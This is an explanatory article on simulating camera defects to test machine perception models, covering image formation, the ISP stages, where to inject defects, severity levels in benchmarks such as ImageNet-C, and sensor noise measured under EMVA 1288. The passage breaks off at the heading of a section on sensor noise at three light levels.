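# Simulating camera defects to test machine perception

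## How a camera makes an image and how tests degrade it

A perception model is a learned program that finds or labels things in images, such as the cars, pedestrians and lane markings in front of a vehicle. Many of the images used to train these models are sharp and well exposed, but a camera on a car, robot or satellite will eventually produce images that are dark, noisy, smeared or partly blocked by mud. Engineers simulate camera defects to find out how a model handles such images before anyone depends on it. They take a clean image, or render one from a virtual scene, and alter it the way a dirty, broken or badly exposed camera would. A defect here means any difference between an image and what the same camera would produce when clean, intact and well exposed.

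Degraded images have figured in real crashes. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, finished the first stage of an inquiry into Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance software. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and includes glare and airborne matter among the conditions of concern. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect that its view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before impact. The inquiry was still gathering evidence in July, when NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Glare and dust are part of the scene rather than camera defects, but they similarly leave the perception model with less information in the image.

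### From light to raw image

Light first passes through the lens, which should focus all the rays from one point in the scene onto one point on the sensor. An unfocused lens spreads each point into a patch, which blurs the image. Glass that bends red and blue light by different amounts leaves coloured fringes along edges. Dirt or water on the outer surface hides or scatters part of the view. Wide-angle lenses also bend straight lines near the border of the image. Even a clean, intact lens does this, so it is not a defect, but a simulation still has to reproduce it. In *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) fitted a standard distortion model to the camera of a small robot vehicle and came within 1% of the true distortion.

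Each pixel behind the lens has its own colour filter, because a pixel alone cannot tell red light from blue. In the common Bayer pattern, half the filters are green and the rest are red or blue. Some automotive sensors use one red filter and three clear ones in each group of four, which captures more light but less colour information. Colour filters typically cause false colour on fine stripes and sharp edges, where neighbouring pixels receive light from different parts of the scene through different filters.

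A pixel collects light for the length of the exposure and turns it into electric charge. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that should receive N of them is typically off by about √N. Stanford's lecture slides *Digital Camera Image Processing* (2026) give the signal-to-noise ratio as N divided by √N, which rises with brightness. A pixel that catches 10,000 photons has a ratio of 100, and one that catches 100 has a ratio of 10, which is why dim images look grainy. A pixel can hold a limited amount of charge, and once it is full, any brighter light is recorded as the same flat white. A longer exposure reduces the noise but smears anything that moves. On sensors with a rolling shutter, which expose each row slightly later than the row above, fast objects also lean or bend.

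An analogue-to-digital converter then turns each pixel's voltage into a whole number, commonly of 10 to 12 bits, which allows 1,024 to 4,096 levels. The electronics add a little noise (read noise), most visible in the dark parts of the image, and the rounding removes slight differences in brightness.

The numbers that come out are the raw image. It has one colour per pixel, and its values are proportional to light, apart from a fixed offset. This makes it a convenient place for simulation, because halving the exposure halves the values above that offset, noise aside. *RAWild* (2026), a paper on object detection from raw images, points out that raw images also keep bit depth and physical information that later processing throws away. It adds that they differ far more from one camera to the next than finished pictures do, because sensors vary in bit depth and in their sensitivity to each colour.

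### From raw image to network input

The image signal processor (ISP) is the hardware or software that turns the raw image into a finished colour image. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) and *FreqAdapt* (2026) describe nearly the same conventional sequence of steps, though real products reorder, merge or skip some of them.

| Step | What it does | What can go wrong |
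|---|---|---|
| Black level | Subtracts the reading that a pixel gives in total darkness | A wrong value turns shadows grey or tints them |
| Demosaicing | Fills in the two colours that each pixel did not measure, from its neighbours | Edges soften and colour bleeds across them |
| White balance | Scales red, green and blue so that a grey surface looks grey under the light of the moment | A wrong estimate tints the whole image |
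| Denoising | Smooths away grain | Too strong a setting wipes out fine texture as well |
| Tone curve | Squeezes the 4,096 levels of a 12-bit raw image into the 256 of an 8-bit one | Detail vanishes in the highlights or in the shadows |
| Compression | Discards fine detail to save space, as JPEG does | Blocky patterns appear and edges smudge |

Many ISPs also replace each dead pixel with a value taken from its neighbours, then sharpen the image. Sharpening can leave bright halos along edges. Hardware failures, which engineers catalogue, can corrupt any of these stages.

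Finally, software shrinks or crops the finished image to the size that the perception model accepts. Elmquist and his co-authors estimated the noise in the finished images from their robot's two-megapixel camera at less than half of one brightness level. Processing and shrinking had removed nearly all of it. A simulation that adds noise to the finished image therefore tests something different from one that adds it to the raw image before the ISP processes it, so the injection point (the stage at which a simulation adds a defect) is part of the test.

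The ISP was designed to make images for human eyes, and a network can do without much of it. In *Optimizing Image Acquisition Systems for Autonomous Driving*, Blasinski, Farrell and colleagues trained two object detectors on simulated street scenes at three stages of processing: raw, demosaiced, and fully processed. The stronger detector did about equally well on all three, while the weaker one was less accurate on raw images. Performance dropped when the training and test images came from different stages. When tested on fully processed images, detectors trained on raw images performed about 20% worse, and those trained on demosaiced images about 10% worse. A perception model is fitted to the output of a particular processing chain, so a change anywhere in that chain can make it less accurate, even when the picture looks fine to a person.

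### Why engineers simulate defects

*Review of the Learning-based Camera and Lidar Simulation Methods* (Haghighi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual objections to testing on real roads: proving safety takes an enormous number of miles, and staging some dangerous situations would be unethical. Waiting for camera defects to appear during a drive is also difficult because they are rare and do not repeat exactly. Mud splashes land differently each time, and the light at dusk changes by the minute.

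Perhaps the worst problem with real degraded photographs is that they have no clean version for comparison. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in a photograph taken through a dirty lens. The dirt may be the cause, or the detector may have missed her anyway because she is small and dressed in black. Finding out would require an image of the same scene at the same instant through a clean lens, which a real camera almost never provides but a simulation has from the start.

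In *VisionSIM*, Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) build a simulator around this advantage. It renders a scene once, without noise and with exact labels for depth, motion and object identity, then replays the frames through models of different sensors. For an ordinary colour camera, the user can set the exposure, the gain, the charge a pixel can hold, the bit depth and the ISP's artefacts, and can change any of them without rendering the scene again. They criticise most general-purpose robot simulators for still producing only the sharp, noise-free image.

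### From a hazard to a set of test images

Safety engineers have a method for deciding which defects to simulate, called a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. They split a system into parts, list each part's parameters, and combine each parameter with a fixed set of guide words, such as "more", "less" or "other than", asking what could happen in each case. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. The parts they examined include the light source, the air, the objects, the camera's optics and electronics, and the vision algorithm. With 52 parameters and 17 guide words, they had 884 combinations to consider, and a year of work produced 947 meaningful entries.

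For the parameter "exposure" in the camera's electronics, the entry under the guide word "less" describes an exposure that is shorter than expected, so the sensor captures less light and detail disappears. Testing this requires numbers for "less". Blasinski and his co-authors chose theirs with a car leaving a tunnel in mind, when automatic exposure needs several frames to settle. They defined a correct exposure as one whose average pixel value is 40% of the sensor's range, then multiplied the exposure time by powers of two from 1/16 to 16. Each scene can therefore yield nine images, four of them too dark and four too bright. The renderer labels each pixel with the object it belongs to, and changing the exposure doesn't move any objects, so all nine images can share one set of labels.

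Testers can simulate a dirty lens using an ordinary photograph instead of a virtual scene. They take a photograph in which people have already labeled the cars, overlay the shape of a mud splash, and darken and blur the pixels under it. They keep the original labels because the cars are still in the same places. Defects that move objects within the image, such as rolling-shutter distortion, take more care because the labels have to move with the objects.

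Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, worked in the other direction, starting with ready-made image effects and matching them to hazards. They judged 954 of the 1,470 entries in a longer version of the list relevant to single images, excluding anything that unfolds over time. Of 50 effects in two popular software collections, 45 matched a hazard. Defocus blur, for example, matches entry 1018, which concerns camera focus.

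Even with a correct label, a test can be unfair if the image is so dark that nobody could see the car. To address this, Hu and colleagues showed altered pictures to about 2,000 people and measured how far each effect could go before human performance suffered. For artificial frost, the limit was 0.84 on a scale of visual change from 0 (no harm to the image) to 1, and up to that limit a model's accuracy should not drop either. This is a sensible way to distinguish a weak model from an image nobody could read. It is less useful for judging safety, because a model's failure endangers the people in the car even when a human could not have seen through the frost either.

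A hazard list can also show what a collection of real images leaves out. Zendel and colleagues found 289 entries relevant to stereo vision, the estimation of distance from two cameras, and searched three well-known test collections for them. The collection that covered the most entries, 194 image pairs from the driving collection KITTI, contained 76. Each missing entry suggests a new test image. The six stereo methods tested also did worse on the listed hazards. Their error rates in image regions that experts had marked as hazardous were 1.05 to 2.23 times the rates over the whole image. Those methods mostly compare patches of pixels by fixed rules, so the figures do not apply directly to learned detectors.

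### Scoring the answers

Studies in this field often test two kinds of perception model. An object detector draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence. A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. Scores for both are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box is the right size but a fifth of its width too far to the left, the two boxes share 80% of one box's area and together cover 120% of it, so the IoU is 0.67. If the box is off by two fifths of its width, these figures become 60% and 140%, and the IoU falls to 0.43. Many tests accept a box only if its IoU is at least 0.5, so the second box would count as both a false alarm and a missed object.

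Average precision (AP) puts the detector's boxes in order of confidence and goes down the list. Say a set of clean images contains four cars, and the detector returns four boxes: right, right, wrong, right. It has missed one car. At each correct box one notes the precision, the share of boxes so far that are right: 1, 1 and 3/4. The car it never found counts as 0. The average over the four cars is 0.69. Now darken the images. The detector returns only three boxes, right, wrong, right, with precisions of 1 and 2/3 at the correct ones, and AP drops to 0.42. The mean over all classes is mAP. (Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve and which IoU they demand, so one should compare AP values only within a benchmark.)

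The usual score for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). If an image has 80 pixels of road and 20 of pedestrian, and the network mistakes half the pedestrian for road, it labels 90% of the pixels correctly. But the IoU is 80/90 for road and only 10/20 for the pedestrian, so the mIoU is 0.69.

### Training, testing and designing cameras

How realistic simulated defects must be depends on their purpose. In training, engineers add degraded images to the data so that the model learns to tolerate the defects, which can be crude or even physically impossible as long as the model improves. In camera design, engineers use simulated images to compare hardware that nobody has built yet, so the simulation must rank the candidate lenses, sensors and ISPs correctly. Blasinski and colleagues wrote their software mainly for camera design, since building and road-testing every candidate would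 be impractical.

Testing requires more of a simulator. Elmquist and his co-authors want one that predicts how a given model will behave in reality, even if that model copes badly with anything unfamiliar. For that purpose, a simulated image must produce the same response from the model as the real image would, whether or not it looks real to a person. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) warns that synthetic images that seem realistic to people may still differ so much statistically from real ones that the test is meaningless.

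*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared many segmentation networks' scores on artificially degraded street images with their scores on ACDC, a collection of real driving images taken in fog, night, rain and snow, and found a high correlation in average performance. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern and concludes that researchers need not go out to photograph bad conditions. That conclusion seems premature, because the correlation shows only that networks that are more robust in simulation tend to be more robust outdoors. It would be just as high if every simulated loss were half the real one. Average scores also don't show which objects a network missed, and ACDC mostly covers bad weather and darkness, with few images from broken or dirty cameras.

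When a detector misses a cyclist in a simulated underexposed image, an engineer wants to know whether it would fail in the same way if the real camera underexposed an image by the same amount.

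## Where to add a defect and how strong to make it

A simulation can add a defect to the light before it reaches the sensor, to the numbers in the raw image, or to the finished picture. Halving the light and halving the finished picture's brightness values give different images, though a test report could describe both as "half the exposure". Adding the defect earlier reproduces more of the camera's behaviour correctly but requires more knowledge of the camera.

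### Computing the light

Liu, Shen and colleagues, in *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications*, start with a simulated scene rather than an existing image. Their open-source software, the ISET tools from Stanford University, extends the simulator that Blasinski and his co-authors used for their tunnel exposures. A traffic simulator places cars, cyclists and pedestrians on a street, and a second program adds buildings and trees. PBRT, a ray tracer, then traces rays from each point on the sensor through the lens into the scene to calculate how much light of each wavelength reaches that point. Finally, ISETCam converts this light into pixel voltages and then into the whole numbers of a raw image.

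Defects enter where they would arise in a camera. The user describes the lens surface by surface, with a refractive index for each wavelength, and colour fringes appear because the simulated glass bends blue light more than red. Cars smear according to their speed and the time the shutter stays open. ISETCam needs the pixel size, the colour filters, the exposure time and the noise of the electronics. Nothing clips a highlight until the light reaches the sensor model, so one rendering of a still scene can yield both a correct exposure and one that is eight times too long. (If anything moves, a new exposure time requires a new rendering, because the smear changes too.)

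Liu and colleagues compared two sensors of the same overall size, one with pixels 6 microns wide and one with pixels 3 microns wide. They fine-tuned a detector on 8,000 real driving photographs and tested it on 1,500 simulated images. The detector performed equally well with both sensors up to about 40 metres. Beyond that, it could detect objects about 5 metres farther away with the smaller pixels at the same average precision. The simulated scenes were all in daylight, and Liu and colleagues expect the larger pixels, which each collect four times as much light, to help after dark.

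The drawback is that the street is artificial. The database held about 200 buildings, 100 vehicles and 80 pedestrians, and a detector may miss some of those pedestrians because they look unrealistic. Comparing each degraded image with its clean rendering removes only part of this problem, because a detector that gives artificial pedestrians low confidence may miss them under a mild defect that would not make it miss pedestrians on a real road.

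A simpler method keeps the renderer and replaces the physical camera with a few image operations. For *VALERIE22*, a synthetic dataset of city streets, Grau and Hagn (2023) rendered images with three colour values per pixel, each proportional to the amount of light. A post-render chain then adds random noise, sets the exposure from the image's histogram and applies a gamma curve, which brightens the dark tones. It also simulates colour fringes and blur. Grau and Hagn tuned the chain to resemble the camera behind Cityscapes, a collection of real European street photographs. The rendered values are floating-point numbers with no practical ceiling, so clouds in a bright sky remain visible when the chain darkens it. But the chain doesn't simulate colour filters or demosaicing, and its noise is equally strong in bright and dark areas, whereas photon noise varies with brightness.

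### Starting from a raw image

*RAWild* includes a simulation that takes labelled raw images of real streets, recorded through real lenses, and makes them look as if other cameras had taken them under other light. After subtracting the black level, it multiplies the values by a factor between 1/8 and 8. It shifts the colour of the light to between the orange of a tungsten lamp (2,500 kelvin) and a very blue daylight (20,000 kelvin), and lets up to 5% of one colour leak into another. It also shifts the black level, flattens the brightest values and rounds the result to 10, 12, 14 or 16 bits. The original labels stay valid. Detector accuracy fell sharply when exposure, light colour or bit depth moved away from the settings the detector was trained on.

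The list of steps contains no photon noise or read noise, so the darkened images have too little noise. Suppose a pixel caught 800 photons, give or take 28. Dividing by eight gives 100, give or take 3.5, whereas a real exposure an eighth as long would give 100, give or take 10. A simulation can add the missing noise. Brightened images have too much noise, because multiplication enlarges the noise along with the signal, and adding noise can't fix this. Neither darkening nor brightening restores clipped highlights. If the sensor recorded the sky as flat white, dividing by eight makes it flat grey, where a shorter exposure would have shown clouds. These gaps matter less for *RAWild*, which aims to make one detector work with many cameras, than they would in a test of one particular camera.

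Raw images with labels are scarce, and most labelled photographs exist only in finished form. Brooks, Mildenhall and colleagues (2018), in *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising*, found a way to work backwards from these. They needed noisy raw images to train a program that removes noise, so they took ordinary photographs from the internet and undid the steps of a typical ISP, last step first:

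1. They assume that the ISP applied the tone curve y = 3x² − 2x³, where x and y run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and reverse it with x = ½ − sin(arcsin(1 − 2y)/3).
2. They raise each value to the power 2.2, which undoes the gamma curve.
3. They convert standard colours to the camera's own, using the inverse of a three-by-three colour matrix. The matrix is a random blend of those of four real cameras.
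4. They undo the white balance by dividing red by 1.9 to 2.4 and blue by 1.5 to 1.9, and undo the overall brightening by multiplying everything by about 0.8.
5. They throw away two of the three colours at each pixel, following the Bayer pattern.
6. They add photon noise and read noise.

The first two steps alone show that pixel values in a finished picture are far from proportional to the light. If two grey pixels have the values 200 and 50 out of 255, one is four times the other in the picture. Undoing the tone and gamma curves turns them into 0.46 and 0.06, so under these assumptions the brighter one received about seven times as much light.

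The gains in step 4 are guesses, because an ordinary photograph rarely comes with its camera's settings. Brooks and colleagues drew their gains from ranges they found in the Darmstadt Noise Dataset, which has 50 real scenes from four cameras. The number of photons is also unknown. A value of 0.46 could stand for 500 photons or 5,000, so whoever runs the simulation has to choose a number, and that choice determines how noisy the image becomes.

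White areas are the hardest to reverse because a finished value of 255 can come from light just bright enough to fill the pixel or from light a hundred times brighter. Dividing by the gains would also turn every white area grey and leave the raw image with almost no clipped pixels, although real raw images have plenty. To avoid this, Brooks and colleagues treat values above 0.9 separately, blending from the divided value back to the original so that pure white stays white. With a divisor of 2, 0.90 becomes 0.45, 0.95 becomes 0.59, and 1 remains 1. *Image Unprocessing* (Dewil, 2022) shows the side effect on a photograph with an almost white path, where slight differences in brightness become abrupt jumps. It also shows that a different choice of gains can fill the same picture with saturated patches. The reconstructed raw image is plausible, but its highlights can differ a lot from those the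 camera recorded.

Noise and compression marks already in the photographs would survive all six steps, so Brooks and colleagues first shrank every photograph to half its width and height. This did no harm in training a noise remover, but in a detector test it would halve the width and height of every distant pedestrian.

*Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) argues against step-by-step inversion in general because the original ISP has already discarded information. It proposes a learned ISP that can run in both directions. This helps with pictures that the new ISP produces, but not with the millions of labelled photographs from ordinary cameras.

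Even so, approximate inversion is much better than none. On the Darmstadt images, the noise remover trained on unprocessed photographs had 14% less error in the finished picture than the same network trained without unprocessing. Without unprocessing, even a network with four times as many channels had more error. Reversing the colour and gain steps reduced error by 7%, while reversing the tone and gamma curves reduced it by about 1%. These results are for noise removal, and a detector may depend on different steps.

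### Altering the finished picture

Most testers add defects to the finished picture, because any labelled photograph will do and a defect takes a few lines of code. But the pixel values in a finished picture are no longer proportional to the light that reached the sensor. Under the curves that Brooks and colleagues assume, halving the exposure would turn a grey value of 200 into about 132 and a value of 50 into about 28. Halving the finished values instead gives 100 and 25, and no other single multiplier would be right for both pixels.

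Clipping causes a larger error when a bright lamp is out of focus. Suppose a headlamp at night fills one pixel and is 50 times brighter than the level at which the sensor clips. If an out-of-focus lens spreads the lamp's light evenly over nine pixels, each still receives more than five times that level, so the camera records a white square of three by three pixels. In a sharp finished picture, the lamp is a single pixel with a value of 255. Blurring that picture spreads the 255 over nine pixels and gives a dim square with a value of 28, so a detector that has trouble with glare would pass the test.

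The finished picture is the correct place to add defects that arise at the end of the imaging chain. In a real camera, JPEG compression acts on finished pixels, and so does a fault in the cable that carries them.

### Why the order matters

Real images often have several defects at once, and the result depends on their order. Suppose a flat grey wall is covered in random noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, with a standard deviation of 9 brightness levels. A filter then replaces each pixel with the average of the three-by-three block around it. The nine errors in each block partly cancel, so the standard deviation falls to 9/√9 = 3. The grain also turns into soft blotches, because neighbouring blocks share six of their nine pixels. If the filter runs before the noise is added, the standard deviation stays at 9 and the noise remains independent from pixel to pixel.

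In a real camera, blurring can happen before or after noise is added. An unfocused lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so a blurred photograph can have sharp grain. The ISP smooths the image after the noise is already there. A program that adds noise and then applies "defocus blur" therefore simulates a focused lens with too much noise reduction. Grau and Hagn list colour fringes and blur after noise, exposure and gamma, but don't state whether the program also applies them in that order. If it does, the simulated lens blurs the sensor's noise, which a real lens can't do.

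Clipping makes the order of operations matter even for multiplication. Doubling a value of 150 gives 300, which clips to 255, and halving that gives about 128. Halving first and then doubling returns the original 150. Saving a file can also add a processing step. In *ImageNet-C*, the benchmark that most numbered severity levels come from, every image went through light JPEG compression after its main defect was added, so the noisy images are also slightly compressed.

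### How severity levels came about

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built *ImageNet-C* to compare classifiers, networks that name the main object in a photograph. They applied 15 effects from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) to the validation images of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each effect had five strengths, which made 75 versions of every image. They asked researchers not to train on these effects, so that the test would measure how well a network performs on effects it has not seen before.

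The five severity levels had no common unit. A level set the spread of the noise for one effect and the quality of the compression for another, and nobody had calibrated level 3 of the two to be equally harmful. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjusted the score because some effects were harder than others. For each effect, they added up a network's error rates over the five levels and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. ResNet-50, one of the stronger networks they tested, had a smaller advantage over AlexNet on damaged images, where it averaged 77% of AlexNet's errors, than on clean ones, where it made 55% as many (23.9% wrong against 43.5%).

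In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) extended the scheme to detectors. They adapted the 15 effects to images of any size and applied them to the datasets PASCAL VOC and COCO, which show everyday scenes, and Cityscapes. Their main score is the mean of the detector's average precision over all 75 combinations of effect and level. Dividing it by the score on clean images gives the share of performance that remains.

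For Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, that share was 60% on PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes. COCO and Cityscapes are the fairer comparison, because the PASCAL score requires an IoU of only 0.5, while the other two also use stricter thresholds. Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes as a possible reason for its lower share. On COCO, a larger feature-extracting network in the same detector raised the share from 50% to 57%, but more elaborate box-drawing stages made almost no difference.

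These benchmarks made it easy to compare detectors, and five severity levels became standard. But an average over all 75 combinations of defect and level gives snow the same weight as JPEG compression and level 5 the same weight as level 1, and no camera encounters them in those proportions. A detector that works well under mild defects but fails under severe ones can get the same average as one that loses a little accuracy at every level, though the two would behave very differently in a car.

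### Measuring the strength of a level

By 2026 there were many libraries of image defects, each with its own strength levels. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. It first classifies their operators, the functions that each apply one defect, by cause and by visible effect. The causes are the environment, the optics and sensor, the ISP and compression, and data transfer. The effects include noise, blur, wrong colour and occlusion. Defocus, camera motion and heavy noise filtering all appear as blur, but they depend on different settings, and a detector that tolerates one may fail on another.

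Becker and colleagues then ran 59 operators, each at five levels, on the 5,000 validation images of COCO. Nineteen operators come from the *ImageNet-C* line, including four extras that its makers had set aside for tuning. Another 24 come from research on how people judge picture quality, and 16 imitate faults in a camera and its circuit board. For each level, they compared the altered images with the clean ones using three measures.

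PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the differences between pixel values. It equals 20 log₁₀(255/E) decibels (dB), where E is the square root of the average squared difference, in brightness levels. An E of 9 gives 29 dB and an E of 3 gives 39 dB, so a higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern of light and dark in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, feeds both images to a trained network and measures how much its internal responses differ. It is 0 for identical images and grows with the difference.

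The *ImageNet-C* line and the picture-quality library each have an operator named "Gaussian blur", which averages every pixel with its neighbours and gives the nearest ones the most weight. Their measured strengths differ:

| Level | *ImageNet-C* line, PSNR (dB) | *ImageNet-C* line, LPIPS | Picture-quality library, PSNR (dB) | Picture-quality library, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 0.17 | 50.0 | 0.00 |
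| 2 | 24.3 | 0.32 | 35.6 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 0.40 | 27.4 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 0.46 | 24.2 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 0.54 | 21.3 | 0.49 |

At level 3, 22.9 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 18 brightness levels, and 27.4 dB to about 11. Level 3 in the picture-quality library is roughly as strong as level 1 in the other. Readers can therefore learn little from comparing two detectors' results on "Gaussian blur, level 3" unless they know which library each tester used.

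A higher severity level doesn't always mean a stronger defect, even within one library. In the *ImageNet-C* line, frost damages the pixels more at level 3 than at level 4. The elastic effect, which stretches and squeezes parts of the picture, is far stronger at level 2 (12.8 dB) than at level 5 (18.2 dB), since lower values mean more damage. It also moves objects without moving their bounding boxes, so some of the lost precision is an error in the test.

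Becker and colleagues tested four detectors and found that the *ImageNet-C* operators generally hurt performance more than the picture-quality operators at the same level. They attribute the difference to purpose, because the *ImageNet-C* operators are stress tests, while the picture-quality operators are meant to show visible steps in quality. The blur figures fit this explanation, but the measurements for the picture-quality library suggest another possible cause.

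Five of its 24 operators show a PSNR of exactly 50 dB at every level: impulse noise, colour shift, quantisation (fewer brightness levels), and two that alter small patches of the picture. Identical images would have an infinite PSNR, so 50 dB is the ceiling, and the supplement calls such entries "identity-like or metric-saturated". A PSNR of 50 dB corresponds to a typical error of 0.8 brightness levels, so the pictures can hardly have changed in either case. Impulse noise turns scattered pixels fully black or white, and the PSNR would fall below 50 dB if it hit more than about one pixel in 25,000. At level 5 it should hit far more than that. Most likely, these operators did nothing when the authors measured them, perhaps because of a software fault. If they also did nothing in the detector tests, the detectors would look perfectly robust to them, and the whole family would seem milder than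 it is.

Other entries for the same library look wrong in the opposite direction. JPEG compression at level 5 has a PSNR of 0.5 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of 241 out of 255, close to swapping black and white everywhere. JPEG compression in *ImageNet-C* never falls below 24 dB. The PSNR for a contrast change jumps from 0.9 dB at level 2 to 37.4 dB at level 3, then returns to 0.9 dB at level 4.

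The blur comparison is still valid despite these problems, because PSNR and LPIPS agree on it. Where the two blurs have nearly the same PSNR, around 24.2 dB, their LPIPS values are also close, at 0.32 and 0.30. At the same point, however, SSIM differs from a perfect score by 0.009 in one library and 0.202 in the other. The two sets of SSIM values were probably computed differently and should not be compared.

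Measuring each level is still the right idea, because a tester who looked only at level numbers would have missed these oddities. The paper's software can also choose levels by measured strength instead of by number. But defects of equal measured strength are not necessarily equally hard for a detector. Brightening a whole picture by 20 brightness levels gives a PSNR of 22 dB, slightly worse than the stronger of the two level-3 blurs, yet it leaves most edges intact, and detectors rely heavily on edges.

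### Physical settings and the test record

If a simulation sets the strength of a defect in physical units instead of numbered levels such as "level 3", an engineer can repeat the test with a real camera. She can set the exposure to 10 milliseconds, point the camera at a street lit at 20 lux (lux measures the light falling on a surface), and look up the camera's read noise in electrons, the charges that light releases in a pixel. She can then see whether the detector fails at the same point as it did in the simulation.

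Defect strengths set in physical units also carry over to other situations. If a cyclist crosses the image at 500 pixels per second, he smears over 5 pixels in a 10-millisecond exposure and over 10 pixels in a 20-millisecond one. With a camera of twice the resolution, the smear covers twice as many pixels but the same share of his body. A blur with a fixed width in pixels would cover only half that share on the sharper camera at the same severity level.

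Camera settings such as exposure time mean little without the sensor's specifications, such as pixel size. Behind the same lens, a 6-micron pixel collects four times as much light in a millisecond as a 3-micron one, so its image is less noisy. Some defects have no natural unit. Exposure time can't describe the damage from a broken memory chip, so a tester has to describe the damage itself, for example as the share of rows that are missing.

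For any test on degraded images, Becker and colleagues recommend recording the library, its levels, the group to which each defect belongs, the choice of images and the measured strength, as well as the order if there are several defects. Another engineer would need somewhat more than this to repeat a camera test. A record for an underexposure test could look like this, with invented values:

| Item | Example |
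|---|---|
| Source images | 2,000 labelled raw images, 12 bits, 1920 × 1080 pixels |
| Sensor | 3-micron pixels, read noise of 3 electrons |
| Injection point | Raw image, after subtraction of the black level |
| Setting | Exposure cut from 8 milliseconds to 1, scene lit at 20 lux |
| Order | Exposure, noise, rounding to 12 bits, ISP, shrinking to 640 × 360 |
| Software | Library and ISP versions, and the seed of the random-number generator |
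| Measured strength | PSNR and LPIPS of the network's input against its clean version |
| Labels | Unchanged, since nothing moves |
| Result | Average precision on clean and on dark images, for each class |

Noise and many weather effects differ on every run unless the seed is fixed. With the same seed, two detectors are tested on images with exactly the same noise, so a difference between their scores cannot come from one of them getting easier images.

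## Sensor noise

Noise is the random error in a pixel's value. Its strength depends on how much light the pixel collected and on a few measurable properties of the sensor. The European Machine Vision Association's standard 1288 (EMVA, 2021) specifies how to measure these properties and what a camera's data sheet must report. A simulation can use these measurements to add the right amount of noise to every part of a raw image, dark or bright.

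### Where the noise comes from

A photon that hits a pixel may release one electron. The share of photons that do so is the pixel's quantum efficiency, so at an efficiency of 50%, 200 photons release 100 electrons on average. The number of electrons varies from one exposure to the next and follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Engineers call this variation photon noise or shot noise, and even a perfect sensor has it.

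Heat also releases electrons, even with the lens cap on. This dark current builds up during the exposure, and the number of electrons fluctuates in the same way. If heat releases 10 electrons per second, a 30-millisecond exposure collects 0.3 on average. A hot sensor that releases 1,000 per second collects 30, give or take 5.5. The camera can subtract the average but not the fluctuation. An earlier release of the EMVA standard included the rule that dark current doubles each time the temperature rises by a fixed amount. The 2021 release drops this rule because many modern sensors do not follow it. An engineer simulating a camera behind a hot windscreen therefore has to measure the sensor's dark current at that temperature.

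The electronics add read noise when they turn the charge into a voltage and amplify it. Read noise is equally strong in dark and bright pixels. Rounding to whole numbers then adds an error spread evenly over one level, with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29 levels. If ten electrons raise the pixel value by one level, the standard deviation is 2.9 electrons, about as much as the read noise of a good sensor.

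Pixels also differ slightly but permanently in their sensitivity and their reading in darkness, and whole rows or columns can share an offset. In a single image these differences look like noise, but they stay the same from frame to frame. A simulation of video should therefore generate them once per camera and reuse them. If it generated new ones for every frame, a tracking program could average away an error that would persist on a real camera.

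### Measuring a real camera

The standard combines the random errors in one equation, given here with simpler symbols:

V = K²D² + 1/12 + K(M − M₀)

V is the variance of a pixel's value from one image to the next, M is its mean value under steady light, and M₀ is its mean value in darkness. K is the gain, the number of levels each electron adds. D is the dark noise in electrons, which combines read noise with the fluctuation of the dark current. The 1/12 comes from rounding. The last term is photon noise. If light releases N electrons on average, it raises the mean by KN and the variance by K²N, which is K times the rise in the mean.

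Plotting the variance against the mean therefore gives a straight line with slope K. The photon transfer method uses this to find the gain without counting any electrons:

1. The engineer points the bare sensor at an evenly lit surface and takes two images at each of at least 50 exposure levels, as well as two in darkness.
2. She averages each pair to get M, then subtracts one image from the other. The permanent differences between pixels cancel out, and half the variance of the result is V. For a one-megapixel sensor, a single pair gives V to within about 0.14%.
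3. She fits a line to the points up to 70% of saturation. Its slope is K.
4. She subtracts 1/12 from the variance of the dark images, takes the square root and divides by K. The result is D.

EMVA illustrates the method with a simulated 12-bit camera that has a gain of 0.1 and a dark noise of 30 electrons. The line of noise variance against brightness starts at about 9.1 and rises by 0.1 for each level of brightness. Measuring the quantum efficiency also requires a light source of known strength, which laboratories can calibrate to within 3 to 5%. A simulator needs the quantum efficiency if it starts from rendered light, but not if it starts from a raw image, because the raw image already records the electrons.

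The method works only if the errors in neighbouring pixels are independent. Demosaicing, denoising and sharpening all break this condition, so the measurement requires raw images. However, phones can suppress noise before they save a raw file, and manufacturers' noise profiles do not account for this, according to *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC* (2025). *SNIC*, a collection of calibrated noisy images, covers four sensors, including one in a smartphone. In a test with a noise-removal network, the gap between results on simulated and real noise was 54 to 64% smaller with careful calibration than with the manufacturers' profiles.

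### One sensor at three light levels

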